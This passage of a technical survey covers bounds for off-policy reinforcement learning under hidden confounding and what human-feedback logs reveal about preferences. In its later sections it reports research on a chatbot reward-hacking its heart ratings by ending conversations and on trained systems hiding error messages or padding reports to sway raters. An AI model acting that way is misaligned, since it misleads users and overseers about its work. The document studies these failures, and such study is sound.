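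Limiting the confounding at each step may not help much. With Λ = 2 and a 60% match, the correct weight for a case at one step is between 0.8 and 1.4 times the weight that ignores hidden facts. If one hidden fact pushes every decision in the same direction, these factors multiply, and after ten steps the range is 0.11 to 29.

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the actions have no effect. A coin flip sets a hidden variable U to 0 or 1, and the final result equals U regardless of the actions. At every step, the odds of action 1 are Γ times as high when U is 1 as when U is 0, where Γ is the parameter of Rosenbaum's model. If Γ is 2 and there is one decision, the logged success rate is 59% for action 1 and 41% for action 0. With ten decisions, it is 97% for cases that always received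 action 1 and 3% for cases that always received action 0. The true rate is 50% for both, and a larger log would make the estimates more precise without correcting this error.

### Fresh and persistent confounders

The error in that example grows so fast because U stays the same throughout the case. A *persistent* confounder like U keeps its value from one step to the next, while a *fresh* confounder takes a new random value at each step. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) gives an example of each. A patient's socio-economic status, which medical records often omit, rarely changes between visits. A central bank responding to oil shocks might reasonably treat an earthquake in an oil field as unrelated to events in earlier quarters.

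With fresh confounders, the logged state contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future. The learner faces an ordinary sequential decision problem, except that the log gives distorted probabilities for what happens next. With persistent confounders, earlier actions and results carry information about the hidden fact, so the logged state alone is no longer enough to predict what follows. Bruns-Smith points out that many standard methods are then biased even if the log came from a randomised trial.

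Most sensitivity methods for sequences assume that hidden confounders are drawn anew at each step. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a 2024 paper on estimating such bounds, explains that this assumption keeps the worst case an ordinary decision problem, which a computer can solve one step at a time. The assumption is hard to believe at a support desk, because a difficult problem usually stays difficult from one message to the next, even though staff may have forgotten a rumour about a fault by then.

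### Confounding at a single step

Namkoong and colleagues allow the hidden fact to persist but assume that it influenced only one decision, at a known step. Their main example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When a patient arrives, an unrecorded condition such as undiagnosed heart failure may affect whether doctors give antibiotics. Namkoong and colleagues assume that a trained team then follows protocols based on recorded measurements.

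For each action at the confounded step, the method reweights later results to make their average as low as possible. The weights must average 1, and no weight may be more than Γ times another. An ordinary regression can compute a lower bound if it gives results below its prediction Γ times as much weight as results above it.

In a simulation with a true Γ of 5, Namkoong and colleagues compared giving antibiotics immediately with withholding them at first. Their bounds showed that giving them immediately was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A cruder bound, which divides every positive result by Γ, stopped showing this at 1.75. However, the simulation was built to have only one confounded decision, and anyone using the method in a real hospital would have to justify assuming the same. The method also ran short of records that matched the policy when there were more than about ten steps.

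Bruns-Smith tested how much the assumption of fresh confounders matters when only the first decision is confounded. In a simulated task where a car must climb a hill, the old policy was worth −18.2 and the new one appeared to be worth −15.7. The lower bound for the new policy was −16.0 with fresh confounders, but −64.5 with Namkoong and colleagues' method, which allows persistent ones, so only the first bound shows an improvement over the old policy. Persistence may not explain the whole gap, because the two methods measure confounding differently and Bruns-Smith's also limits how far the hidden confounder can change the next state. When both methods used the same value of Γ, the bounds that allow persistence improved on two of the four test problems and stayed useless on the other two.

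### Processes with no fixed end

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, study the long-run average reward of a process that never stops, which lets them avoid multiplying weights along a record. Let w(s) be the ratio of how often the new policy visits state s to how often the old one did. In the long run, visits to each state must balance the visits to the states that lead to it, which gives an equation for w. The equation also contains the unknown probabilities with which the old policy acted on hidden facts, which Λ limits. The method searches the permitted probabilities for the lowest average reward.

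The resulting bounds are sharp, but the search is hard, so exact solutions are practical only for small problems. The method evaluates a given policy and does not learn a new one.

The method requires w(s) to be the same whatever the hidden fact is. Kallus and Zhou say that this allows both confounders drawn anew at each step and facts fixed for each individual, such as socio-economic status. The second claim seems too broad. Suppose staff pass angry customers to a person more often than calm ones, and the new policy ignores anger. In the log, angry customers then reach the states that follow a person's involvement more often. If anger has no other effect, the new policy removes that difference, so w(s) must differ between the two groups. Bruns-Smith treats the method as one for confounders drawn anew at each step, which is the safer reading.

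### Robust fitted-Q iteration

*Fitted-Q iteration* applies the Bellman update with a regression, working backwards from the last step. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, replace the average in each update with the lowest average that Λ allows. Let Y be the reward plus the value of the next state, and let e be the logged probability of the action. The lowest average is

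α × (average of Y) + (1 − α) × (average of the worst 1/(Λ + 1) of Y), with α = e + (1 − e)/Λ.

With a single step, this gives the earlier sensitivity bounds. For people at the desk with Λ = 2, α is 0.7 and the worst third of results averages 0.70, so the bound is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.84.

In the earlier example, the desk can make a second attempt after the system fails, and a later resolution counts for 0.9. Suppose staff passed half of the failed requests to people, who resolved 80% of the requests they received. The table shows the lowest possible values.

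| Choice | Λ = 1 | Λ = 2 | Λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed request to a person | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| New request to the system, then to a person if it fails | 0.916 | 0.845 | 0.776 |
| New request straight to a person | 0.900 | 0.840 | 0.780 |

Trying the system first is still slightly better at Λ = 2 but loses that advantage at Λ = 3 because it relies on two confounded decisions. At Λ = 2, hidden confounding lowers its value by 7.1 points, and the second decision accounts for about half of that. In Bruns-Smith's experiments with up to 200 steps, the gap between the bound and the unconfounded value also grew with the number of steps, even though the confounders were drawn anew at each step.

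For problems with many states, Bruns-Smith and Zhou estimate the cut-off for the worst outcomes, then fit the bound by regression, with a correction that reduces the effect of errors in the cut-off. The bounds are sharp when there are two actions, but with more they can be too wide, though still valid, because the worst cases for different actions may require probabilities that do not add up to one.

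The method assumes that the hidden fact at each step does not depend on earlier states, actions or hidden facts. If that is true, earlier history should not help to predict the next state once the current state and action are known, which the manager can check in the log. If requests that began with a long message were still harder to resolve at the second attempt, the manager would have to add message length to the state or give up the assumption. The desk's figures in the table probably fail this check, since whatever made a request hard for the system may also make it hard for a person.

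### Penalising disagreement between possible worlds

In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) allow a hidden fact that stays fixed for a whole case and do not require a limit like Λ. They train several models of how the log could have arisen. Each model has its own version of the hidden fact, the behaviour policy and the value function, and all of them must fit the logged data. They then estimate a new policy's value under each model. They call the variance between these estimates *delphic uncertainty* and subtract a multiple of it from the target of each Bellman update in conservative Q-learning.

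In a sepsis simulation that hid whether patients had diabetes, this uncertainty did not shrink with more data, and it grew with the strength of the confounding. It was highest for vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the only treatment whose effects depended on diabetes.

Pace and colleagues also used records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays. They deleted variables such as age and diagnosis to create hidden confounding, then used the deleted variables to estimate each learned policy's value. One method they compared was *behaviour cloning*, which trains a program to imitate the actions in the log. Here Γ is the largest ratio between an action's probabilities under two values of the hidden fact.

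| Deleted variables | Γ | Behaviour cloning | Conservative Q-learning | Delphic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| None | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

The new method did best when confounding was strong and lost little when it was weak. A blind comparison of policies by six clinicians also supported the method. But the evaluation can correct only for the variables that the researchers deleted, so anything the hospital never recorded could still bias all the scores.

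The penalty is also not a bound. In the earlier story about hard requests, people would have resolved 92% of all requests and the system 60%. In the story about muddled requests, both would have resolved 78%. If a designer's models contained just these two worlds, the variance would be 0.005 for people and 0.008 for the system, and the learner would choose people however large the penalty weight. But the log also fits a world in which people would have failed on every request that the system answered. That world affects the penalty only if training happens to find something like it, which depends on the designer's choice of models. Pace and colleagues found that a subset of the compatible worlds was enough to improve results, but this does not guarantee anything about the worlds left out.

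### The causal Bellman bound

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) derives a lower bound that does not require Λ. It assumes fresh confounders and a known lowest reward m. Let p(a | s) be the share of logged cases in state s that received action a.

The derivation applies the no-assumption bound twice. When the log's action was a, the logged rewards and next states show what a leads to. In the remaining share, 1 − p(a | s), nobody observed the result of a, so the bound assumes the lowest reward, m, followed by the worst possible next state. Write V(s) for the highest value of Q(s, a) over the actions in state s. Then

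Q(s, a) = p(a | s) × [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)] + (1 − p(a | s)) × [m + γ min V],

where r and P are the average reward and the transition probabilities in the log, and the minimum is over all states. Repeating this update multiplies the difference between any two sets of starting values by at most γ, so it settles on a single solution. That solution is never above the true value of the best policy.

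With one step there is no next state, so the formula becomes p(a | s) × r(s, a) + (1 − p(a | s)) × m. At the desk, where m is 0, it gives 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 for the system and 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 for people. These are the no-assumption lower bounds, and the rule selects action 0, the system, which has the higher bound.

If the log matches the policy 60% of the time at each of ten steps, the reward comes only at the end, and the worst state is worth nothing, the bound is 0.6% of the success rate in the log. With a 99% match at each step, it would be 90% of that rate. The bound is therefore informative over many steps only for policies that stay very close to the log.

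### Twelve masked Atari games

Li and colleagues built the bound into a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action from the screen of a video game. Their network, Causal-DQN, uses every recorded move to update the value estimates of all the actions. The action that the demonstrator took gets the usual Bellman target, and each of the others gets the worst case, m + γ min V. Causal-DQN estimates the minimum from a random sample of states, which can give a value higher than the true minimum, so it loses the strict guarantee.

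They tested it on twelve Atari games. A trained program, the demonstrator, played with the whole screen visible, while the learner saw a screen with parts masked. In Pong, for example, the mask hid the opponent's paddle. Each program trained for 1 million steps, and the results are averages over five random seeds. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator 1, the mean scores were:

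| Learner | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Causal-DQN | 1.04 |
| Standard network, same confounded data | 0.10 |
| Standard network with memory, same confounded data | 0.09 |
| Standard network that played the masked games itself | 0.13 |

Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games, but only narrowly in Pong (21.0 against 20.8) and Q\*bert (4,458.5 against 4,420.6). In Breakout it scored 131 against the demonstrator's 219.

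### Robustness or imitation?

These results show that the bound greatly improves a standard deep Q-network trained on a skilled player's moves. They do not show that it does so by correcting for hidden confounding. Writing F for the worst case m + γ min V, and G(s, a) for the value that the log suggests, the bound becomes

Q(s, a) = F + p(a | s) × [G(s, a) − F].

To be chosen, an action that the demonstrator took on 10% of similar screens must therefore look more than nine times as far above the worst case as one taken on 90%. With a skilled and consistent demonstrator, the rule will nearly always choose the demonstrator's usual move. The rule also takes results into account, so it is not pure imitation. If the desk's staff had passed 45% of requests to people, with the same success rates, the bound would have chosen people even though the system was the more common choice. But in a game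 where the demonstrator plays well, imitation alone might explain most of the score.

One could test this by training a behaviour-cloning program on the same masked screens. Neither the paper's main results nor its appendix includes that comparison or one with conservative Q-learning. The standard networks are weak baselines because they tend to overestimate the value of moves that the demonstrator rarely made, even without confounding. The network that played for itself had no skilled player to learn from, and Li and colleagues report that its scores usually start to rise only after 3 million steps.

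Imitation alone could also explain a score higher than the demonstrator's. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator reacts to irrelevant parts of the screen, but a cloning program that saw only the masked screen could not react to them either. Choosing the demonstrator's most common move could also remove some of its occasional mistakes. But cloning can fail when the demonstrator acts on something hidden, and Bareinboim and colleagues treat the conditions under which it succeeds as a separate research problem. A comparison with cloning would therefore be informative. Cloning is a serious competitor, since it scored higher than conservative Q-learning in six of the seven most confounded settings in Pace and colleagues' study, though often by a small margin.

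The appendix repeats the experiment with a second, generally stronger demonstrator, and the mean score falls to 0.55. In Boxing, this demonstrator fights in the right half of the ring, which the mask hides, and Causal-DQN scored −17. When the mask covered the left half instead, Causal-DQN scored 100, the maximum. The method therefore needs a demonstrator who succeeds where the learner can see, as imitation learning does.

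Two features of the set-up also limit what the games can show about learning from logs. First, the program collected new moves from the demonstrator throughout training instead of learning from a fixed log, and some of those moves were random and therefore free of hidden confounding. Second, the masked facts persist, since a paddle's position in one frame largely determines its position in the next, and this violates the assumption behind the bound.

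*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) instead turns the equation into an upper bound and uses it to guide a learner, which then trains in the live environment. Live training can correct a poor start, so this design does not isolate what the lower bound adds to logged data.

### Combining several logs

Extra data can sometimes narrow a range to a single answer. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) shows how to learn a policy for a target setting from logs collected in several others. One log might contain an instrument, and another a *proxy*, a logged variable that reflects the hidden confounder. A desk could use the number of capital letters in a message as a proxy for anger. The method identifies the effect of each action in the target setting by solving equations for a *bridge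 function*, a function of variables like these that stands in for the hidden confounder.

Liao and colleagues' method requires knowing which causal relationships are the same in every setting. It also requires *completeness*, which means roughly that the proxies vary enough with the hidden confounder to reveal every difference that matters. For sequences of decisions, next states must also follow normal distributions around a linear model's predictions. Under these conditions, Liao and colleagues prove limits on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. For single decisions with simple linear models, the limit shrinks as one over the square root of the number of cases, the same rate as without confounding. Their numerical experiments support the method.

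Liao and colleagues then apply a pessimism penalty, but it covers only sampling error. If completeness fails, the penalty still shrinks as the logs grow, and the estimate can converge to the wrong value. Bruns-Smith and Zhou object to such methods because nobody can verify completeness from the data and small errors in the data can cause large errors in the solution. A manager with good proxies may still prefer these methods to a bound that is almost uninformative after ten steps, but should also calculate how the choice would change under a plausible Λ.

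### Maximin and regret over a sequence

The table compares the methods that do not claim to identify the effect.

| Method | Hidden fact | Limit on its influence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namkoong and colleagues | May persist, but affects one decision | Γ | Lower bound for a given policy |
| Kallus and Zhou | Fresh | Λ | Bounds on a given policy's long-run average |
| Bruns-Smith | Fresh | Λ, with an optional limit on next states | Lower bound for a given policy |
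| Bruns-Smith and Zhou | Fresh | Λ | Maximin policy |
| Li and colleagues | Fresh | None | Maximin policy |
| Pace and colleagues | Fixed for each case | None | Policy with a penalty, no bound |

Both methods that learn a policy from bounds use maximin, so the earlier objections to it apply. Without Λ, maximin tends especially strongly to favour common actions.

Maximin is popular here partly because it is easy to compute. Working backwards, the learner needs only the lowest possible value of each state. These values are not enough to compute regret, because regret compares a policy with the best policy in the same environment, and the best policy may have led to quite different states.

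For the desk with a second attempt, the manager can still do the calculation by hand. With Λ = 2, trying the system first is worth between 0.845 and 0.944, and going straight to a person is worth between 0.840 and 0.930. If the extremes can occur together, the largest regret is 8.5 points for trying the system first and 10.4 for going straight to a person. Under minimax regret, the manager would send 45% of new requests straight to a person. With only one attempt and the same Λ, the manager would send them all. With many steps, there are too many policies to compare this way.

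A minimax-regret plan can also change halfway through, because options that are no longer available stop affecting regret. Bruns-Smith and Zhou prevent a similar inconsistency for maximin by assuming that the worst case can vary separately at each step.

According to Liao and colleagues, Carranza and Athey minimised worst-case regret over mixtures of the populations behind several logs. This addresses uncertainty about which population the policy will serve, but not about how hidden facts shaped the logs. None of the sequential methods in the table minimises regret under hidden confounding. The nearest practical substitute is max-min gain, using ARMOR with a set of environments that allows for a chosen Λ.

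## What human feedback logs reveal about preferences

The result in a human feedback log is a person's judgement of a system's output, whereas in the logs discussed so far it was a fact, such as whether the desk resolved a request. Most users never give a judgement, and those who do may have seen only part of what the system did.

Feedback logs come in two kinds. In a ratings log, users can react to a single answer with a thumbs-up or a heart, or ignore it. In a comparison log, a person chooses between two answers to the same *prompt*, the message the system has to answer. Designers use either kind to fit a *reward model*, a program that scores answers, and then train the system to produce answers that score high.

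### From choices to rewards

Most reward models for comparisons use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and answers A and B, it assumes that

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

where r(x, A) is the reward of answer A. If people choose A over B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference in reward is log 3, or 1.10. If they choose B over a third answer C 60% of the time, that difference is 0.41. The difference between A and C must then be 1.50, so the model predicts that people would choose A over C 82% of the time, even if nobody ever compared them.

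Real logs seldom contain the same pair of answers twice, so designers use a neural network to calculate r from the text. Training adjusts the network to minimise

−Σ log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer)),

which raises the rewards of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) applies the same formula without a separate reward model, by expressing the reward through the system's own probabilities of giving each answer.

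With ratings, the network predicts whether a single answer will get a positive reaction, so σ applies to one score instead of the difference between two. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with hearts that users left on messages from Meta's chatbot. They counted every message without a heart as a negative example, and only about 0.1% of messages received one.

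### Ratings as missing data

A user who does not rate an answer still has an opinion of it, so the earlier argument about missing outcomes applies. Suppose 5% of users rate a chatbot's answer and 80% of those approve. Approving raters make up 4% of all users, and the 95% who did not rate it could all disapprove or all approve, so approval among all users lies between 4% and 99%.

A limit on *rating bias* narrows this range. Let k be a satisfied user's probability of rating divided by a dissatisfied user's. Satisfied users are then over-represented among raters by a factor of k, so

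odds of approval among all users = odds of approval among raters ÷ k.

If 80% of raters approve of a chatbot, the odds of approval among raters are 4 to 1. If satisfied users are between half and twice as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones, the odds among all users are between 2 to 1 and 8 to 1, so approval is between 67% and 89%. For a second chatbot with 70% approval among raters, the range under the same assumption is 54% to 82%.

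These ranges overlap, so they seem to leave open which chatbot users prefer. But the extremes of the two ranges come from different values of k. If the same k applies to both chatbots, the log does identify the ranking:

| Rating bias k | First chatbot | Second chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 53.8% | 12.8 points |
| 1 | 80.0% | 70.0% | 10.0 points |
| 1/2 | 88.9% | 82.4% | 6.5 points |

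Dividing both odds by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger, so the first chatbot stays ahead for every k, including values outside the assumed limits. This holds even if the two chatbots have very different shares of users who rate, because k depends only on how likely satisfied users are to rate compared with dissatisfied users.

If each chatbot can have its own k between 1/2 and 2, the difference could be anything from −15.7 to 35.0 points. The ranking's breakdown point is 4 ÷ (7/3), or 1.71: the ranking reverses when the first chatbot's k is more than 1.71 times the second's. An analyst could defend the ranking by arguing that nothing about the first chatbot makes satisfied users much keener to rate.

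### When one system attracts more ratings

That argument would have failed for some of the chatbots that Han and colleagues tested. They trained three versions, with no, moderate and high weight on predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and 28% with the high weight, while helpfulness scores fell by about 4% and 16%.

The high-weight version had also learned to end conversations. Users often leave a heart as a closing gesture, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one as the average message. Their share of all messages rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. It also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the system exploits its measure of success. The new version changed how often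 satisfied users reacted, so the bias from missing ratings was no longer the same across chatbots.

The extra goodbyes cannot explain most of the increase. If each one doubled the chance of a heart, they would add only about 2% to the total. The chatbot also became more cheerful, which may have pleased users or only prompted more reactions. Random assignment shows that the new version caused more hearts, but not that it satisfied more people. If only satisfied users leave hearts and the heart rate is 0.1%, the satisfaction rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%.

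Hearts carry some information about satisfaction. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in their second week. But this is a comparison between users, so it does not show that a chatbot that collects more hearts will keep more users.

### Using transcripts to narrow the range

A company usually keeps the conversations of users who gave no rating. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, use a language model to judge every conversation, then calculate sharp bounds on the average rating. They assume that, among users with the same opinion, the model's judgement is unrelated to whether the user left a rating. The judgements do not have to be accurate.

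Suppose the language model judges that the first chatbot solved the problem for 90% of the raters who approved and 30% of those who disapproved. Under the assumption, the same percentages apply to users who did not rate. If the language model gives a positive judgement for 72% of those users, their approval rate q must satisfy

0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.72,

so q is 70%, and approval among all users is 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.70 = 70.5%. The language model's mistakes do no harm here, because the raters reveal how often it makes them. With a five-point rating and a yes-or-no judgement, several distributions of ratings would fit, and the result would be a range.

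The assumption could fail if the language model's judgements depended on something that also affects who rates. For example, talkative customers might leave more ratings and also receive better judgements than quiet customers with the same opinion. The method's sensitivity analysis limits how strongly the odds of rating may depend on the judgement and gives sharp bounds for each limit.

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which annotators had rated from 1 to 5. Language models playing different people decided which ratings to hide. The bounds on the average rating were 2.05 points wide without the judgements and 0.23 points wide with them. Yes-or-no judgements gave the narrowest bounds, 0.16 points wide on average. Asking the language model to imitate the particular customer seemed riskier, because the model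 could then pick up traits that affect whether that customer rates.

The improvement is large, but most real logs would be harder than this test. The bounds without judgements were 2.05 points wide on a scale from 1 to 5, which means that only about half of the ratings were missing. If 95% were missing, those bounds would be 3.8 points wide. Real customers might also have reasons for rating or not rating that the simulated customers did not have.

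### What comparisons leave open

A comparison log avoids part of this problem if everyone who sees a pair has to choose. But even an unlimited number of choices leaves several features of the rewards undetermined.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the Bradley–Terry model identifies only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to one prompt would leave every predicted choice the same. These differences are enough to pick the best answer, but the support desk's manager also wants to know when to pass a request to a person. Customers can choose the better of two useless automatic replies as easily as the better of two good ones, so their choices do not show whether either reply was adequate. Offering a person as one of the options would supply the missing comparison.

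Comparisons of complete sequences of decisions do not fully determine how the total reward divides among the steps. This ambiguity does not affect which policy is best, because that depends only on the totals.

The choice model sets the scale of the rewards. A 75% preference implies a difference of 1.10 only because the function σ fixes how noisy people's choices are. If choices were ten times as noisy, the same preference would imply a difference of 11. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) allows any increasing function in place of σ. The log then cannot identify the scale, because rewards ten times as large fit equally well if the function is stretched by the same factor.

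The best policy can still be identified if the designer fixes how far the system may depart, on average, from a reference system. With the usual measure of departure, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β),

where π_ref(y | x) is the reference system's probability of giving answer y, and β takes whatever value meets the limit. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes β ten times as large and leaves the policy unchanged. A constant for each prompt also cancels. If the designer fixed β instead of the limit, the scale would matter again.

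For this result, Kallus also assumes that the class of policies contains the best one, that the comparisons cover the answers the reference system gives, and that there is enough variety among at least three possible answers. For three answers A, B and C, the difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, which restricts the shape of the unknown function.

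Noise in raters' choices makes feedback logs more informative. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that Bradley–Terry noise reveals the size of reward differences, because raters make more mistakes when two options are close in value. If raters never made mistakes, the log would reveal only the order of the options. It could show that A is better than B and B is better than C, but not whether B is better than an even chance of A or C.

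The choice model is an assumption about people, and the design of the rating task can affect whether it holds. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short routes of a simulated vehicle. One common model assumes people compare the rewards collected along each route, and another assumes they compare how far each route falls short of the best decisions. Showing participants the totals that one model uses, or training them to use that model, brought their choices close to it. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings. Logs from two differently designed tasks could therefore lead to different fitted rewards even if the raters wanted the same thing.

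Pooling raters' choices hides differences between raters. Suppose 60% of choices favour A over B. Every rater may be unsure and choose A 60% of the time, or 60% of raters may always want A and the rest always want B. If there are two such groups, the system could please everyone by giving each group its favourite answer, but a log that does not record who made each choice would look the same in both cases. Asking each rater twice would distinguish them, because the two answers would match 52% of the time if everyone was unsure and every time if there were two groups.

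Pooling can also change which answer gets the highest reward. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to either alternative. But if each pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest reward, because B wins 70% of its comparisons and A only 60%. Removing C from the log would put A first. This kind of scoring is known as the *Borda count*. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report a more general result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that averaging over unrecorded differences between raters amounts to a Borda count.

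### The feasible reward set

The *feasible reward set*, which is the identified set for rewards, contains all reward functions that fit the human feedback received. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, build it by intersecting the sets R_f, where R_f contains all reward functions compatible with a piece of feedback f. Further feedback can therefore only remove reward functions from the feasible set.

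Suppose there is one prompt with three possible answers, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each combination of rewards is then a point in a cube. If raters always choose the better answer, the set shrinks as follows:

| New feedback | Condition it adds | Share of the cube left |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | All |
| Raters choose A over B | r(A) ≥ r(B) | One half |
| Raters choose B over C | r(B) ≥ r(C) | One sixth |
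| Raters choose A over C | Nothing new | One sixth |

The last comparison adds nothing because the first two already imply it. Asking instead whether raters prefer B to an even chance of A or C would remove more of the set.

Comparisons are more informative under the Bradley–Terry model. If 60% of choices favour A over B, r(A) must exceed r(B) by 0.41, which restricts the rewards to a flat slice of the cube. If 55% of choices also favour B over C, r(B) must exceed r(C) by 0.20, which leaves only a line. Along this line, r(C) runs from 0 to 0.39 and the other two rewards rise with it. Further comparisons among these three answers cannot shorten the line, because they do not determine the constant added to all three rewards for the prompt.

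The model now predicts that 65% of choices will favour A over C. If an unlimited log showed 50%, no reward function would fit all three comparisons and the feasible set would be empty. An empty set means that an assumption is wrong, as it does when the intervals from an instrument do not overlap. In a real log the percentages also have sampling error, so if 600 out of 1,000 choices favour A over B, the difference in reward could be from about 0.28 to 0.53.

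### When users write their own prompts

Many companies ask the user who wrote a prompt to choose between two answers, so the user's aim can influence both the prompt and the choice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more technical questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on these choices may wrongly predict that everybody prefers technical answers to technical questions.

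They tested how much this matters with a public set of comparisons. One part has ordinary requests, with answers that people judged for helpfulness. The other has prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and people judged those answers for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added artificial judgements of each part by the other standard, so the log could show what users with either aim would choose for both kinds of prompt.

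A parameter ρ set the probability that a user's aim matched the type of prompt. At ρ = 0.5 the two were unrelated, and at ρ = 1 users who cared about helpfulness wrote only ordinary requests and the others wrote only harmful prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar created six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, with ρ from 0.5 to 1, and trained three reward models on each. All three models received the user's aim:

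- The base model took the aim as one more input to a single network.
- The multihead model learned one shared summary of each prompt and answer, then used a separate scoring network for each aim.
- The adversarial model added a network that tried to guess the aim from the shared summary, and training pushed the summary to make this guess fail.

The table gives the percentage of new choices that each model predicted correctly, where guessing would score 50%. In the mismatched tests, the aim did not match the type of prompt.

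| ρ in training | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 66.3 |
| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 67.6 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 68.4 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 68.4 |

Accuracy on mismatched cases fell steadily as ρ rose, but a designer who tested only on matched cases would think that the log with ρ = 1 was at least as good as any other. The adversarial model helped while the log still contained some mismatched cases. At ρ = 0.9, with 3,000 mismatched cases out of 30,000, it was 5.4 points more accurate than the base model. At ρ = 1, overlap failed completely, and no change to the network could supply the missing choices. The adversarial model was then slightly worse than the base model.

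The problem is harder in practice than in the experiment in one respect. The models received each user's aim, but real logs rarely record it, so the aim would be a hidden confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users for their reasons, or assigning prompts to raters at random.

They do not calculate bounds, but the earlier method would apply. Suppose 20% of users write technical medical questions, and 90% of these users choose the technical answer. If all users had to judge those questions, between 18% and 98% would choose the technical answer. A limit, similar to Λ for the staff's choices, on how strongly users' aims affect what they ask would narrow this range.

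### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters may also misjudge an answer because they cannot see how the system produced it. For instance, ChatGPT users can rate an answer without seeing the web pages the system read. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what a system learns from such feedback. They assume that raters use the part they saw to form a belief about what happened, then compare options by expected reward under that belief. Standard training therefore favours behaviour that looks good to the raters.

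In Lang and colleagues' main example, a system installs software and the user sees only a log of messages. The system can hide error messages. If users believe that a log without errors usually means nothing went wrong, the system learns to hide its failures. This is *deceptive inflation*, in which the system gets better ratings by making raters overestimate it more. If users instead distrust a short log, the system can learn to print long reports that they would rather not read, to prove that it did the work. This is *overjustification*, in which the system makes the result worse for users to stop raters from underestimating it.

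Lang and colleagues consider the case where what happened fully determines what raters see. They prove that a policy that looks best but is not truly best must then show at least one of the two faults, compared with a truly best policy that does not look best.

Knowing exactly what raters believe would help, but it might not be enough. Suppose users who see a log without errors think there is an 80% chance that the system reported honestly and a 20% chance that it hid its errors. On a scale from 0 to 10, their choices imply that such a log is worth 5. The choices then reveal only that

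0.8 × (value of honest reporting) + 0.2 × (value of hiding errors) = 5.

Honest reporting is worth between 3.75 and 6.25, but hiding errors could be worth anything from 0 to 10. The feedback therefore gives the widest bounds for the behaviour that the designer most needs to rule out. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons and known beliefs, the designer cannot use the log to distinguish two reward functions if the difference between their totals has the same average under every belief that raters might form.

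Standard training chose a suboptimal policy in four tests. A learner that knew the raters' beliefs found the best policy in three of them, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck because the feedback had not determined the answer. The raters were simulated, but they cite other studies that found similar deception when evaluators had limited time or information.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a learner that must infer hidden facts, such as a user's intentions, from what it observes. They prove a limit on how far the estimated reward can be from the true one when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. One part of this limit shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but another part comes from errors in the learner's model of the situation and does not shrink. The result does not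 give the range of rewards that fit the log.

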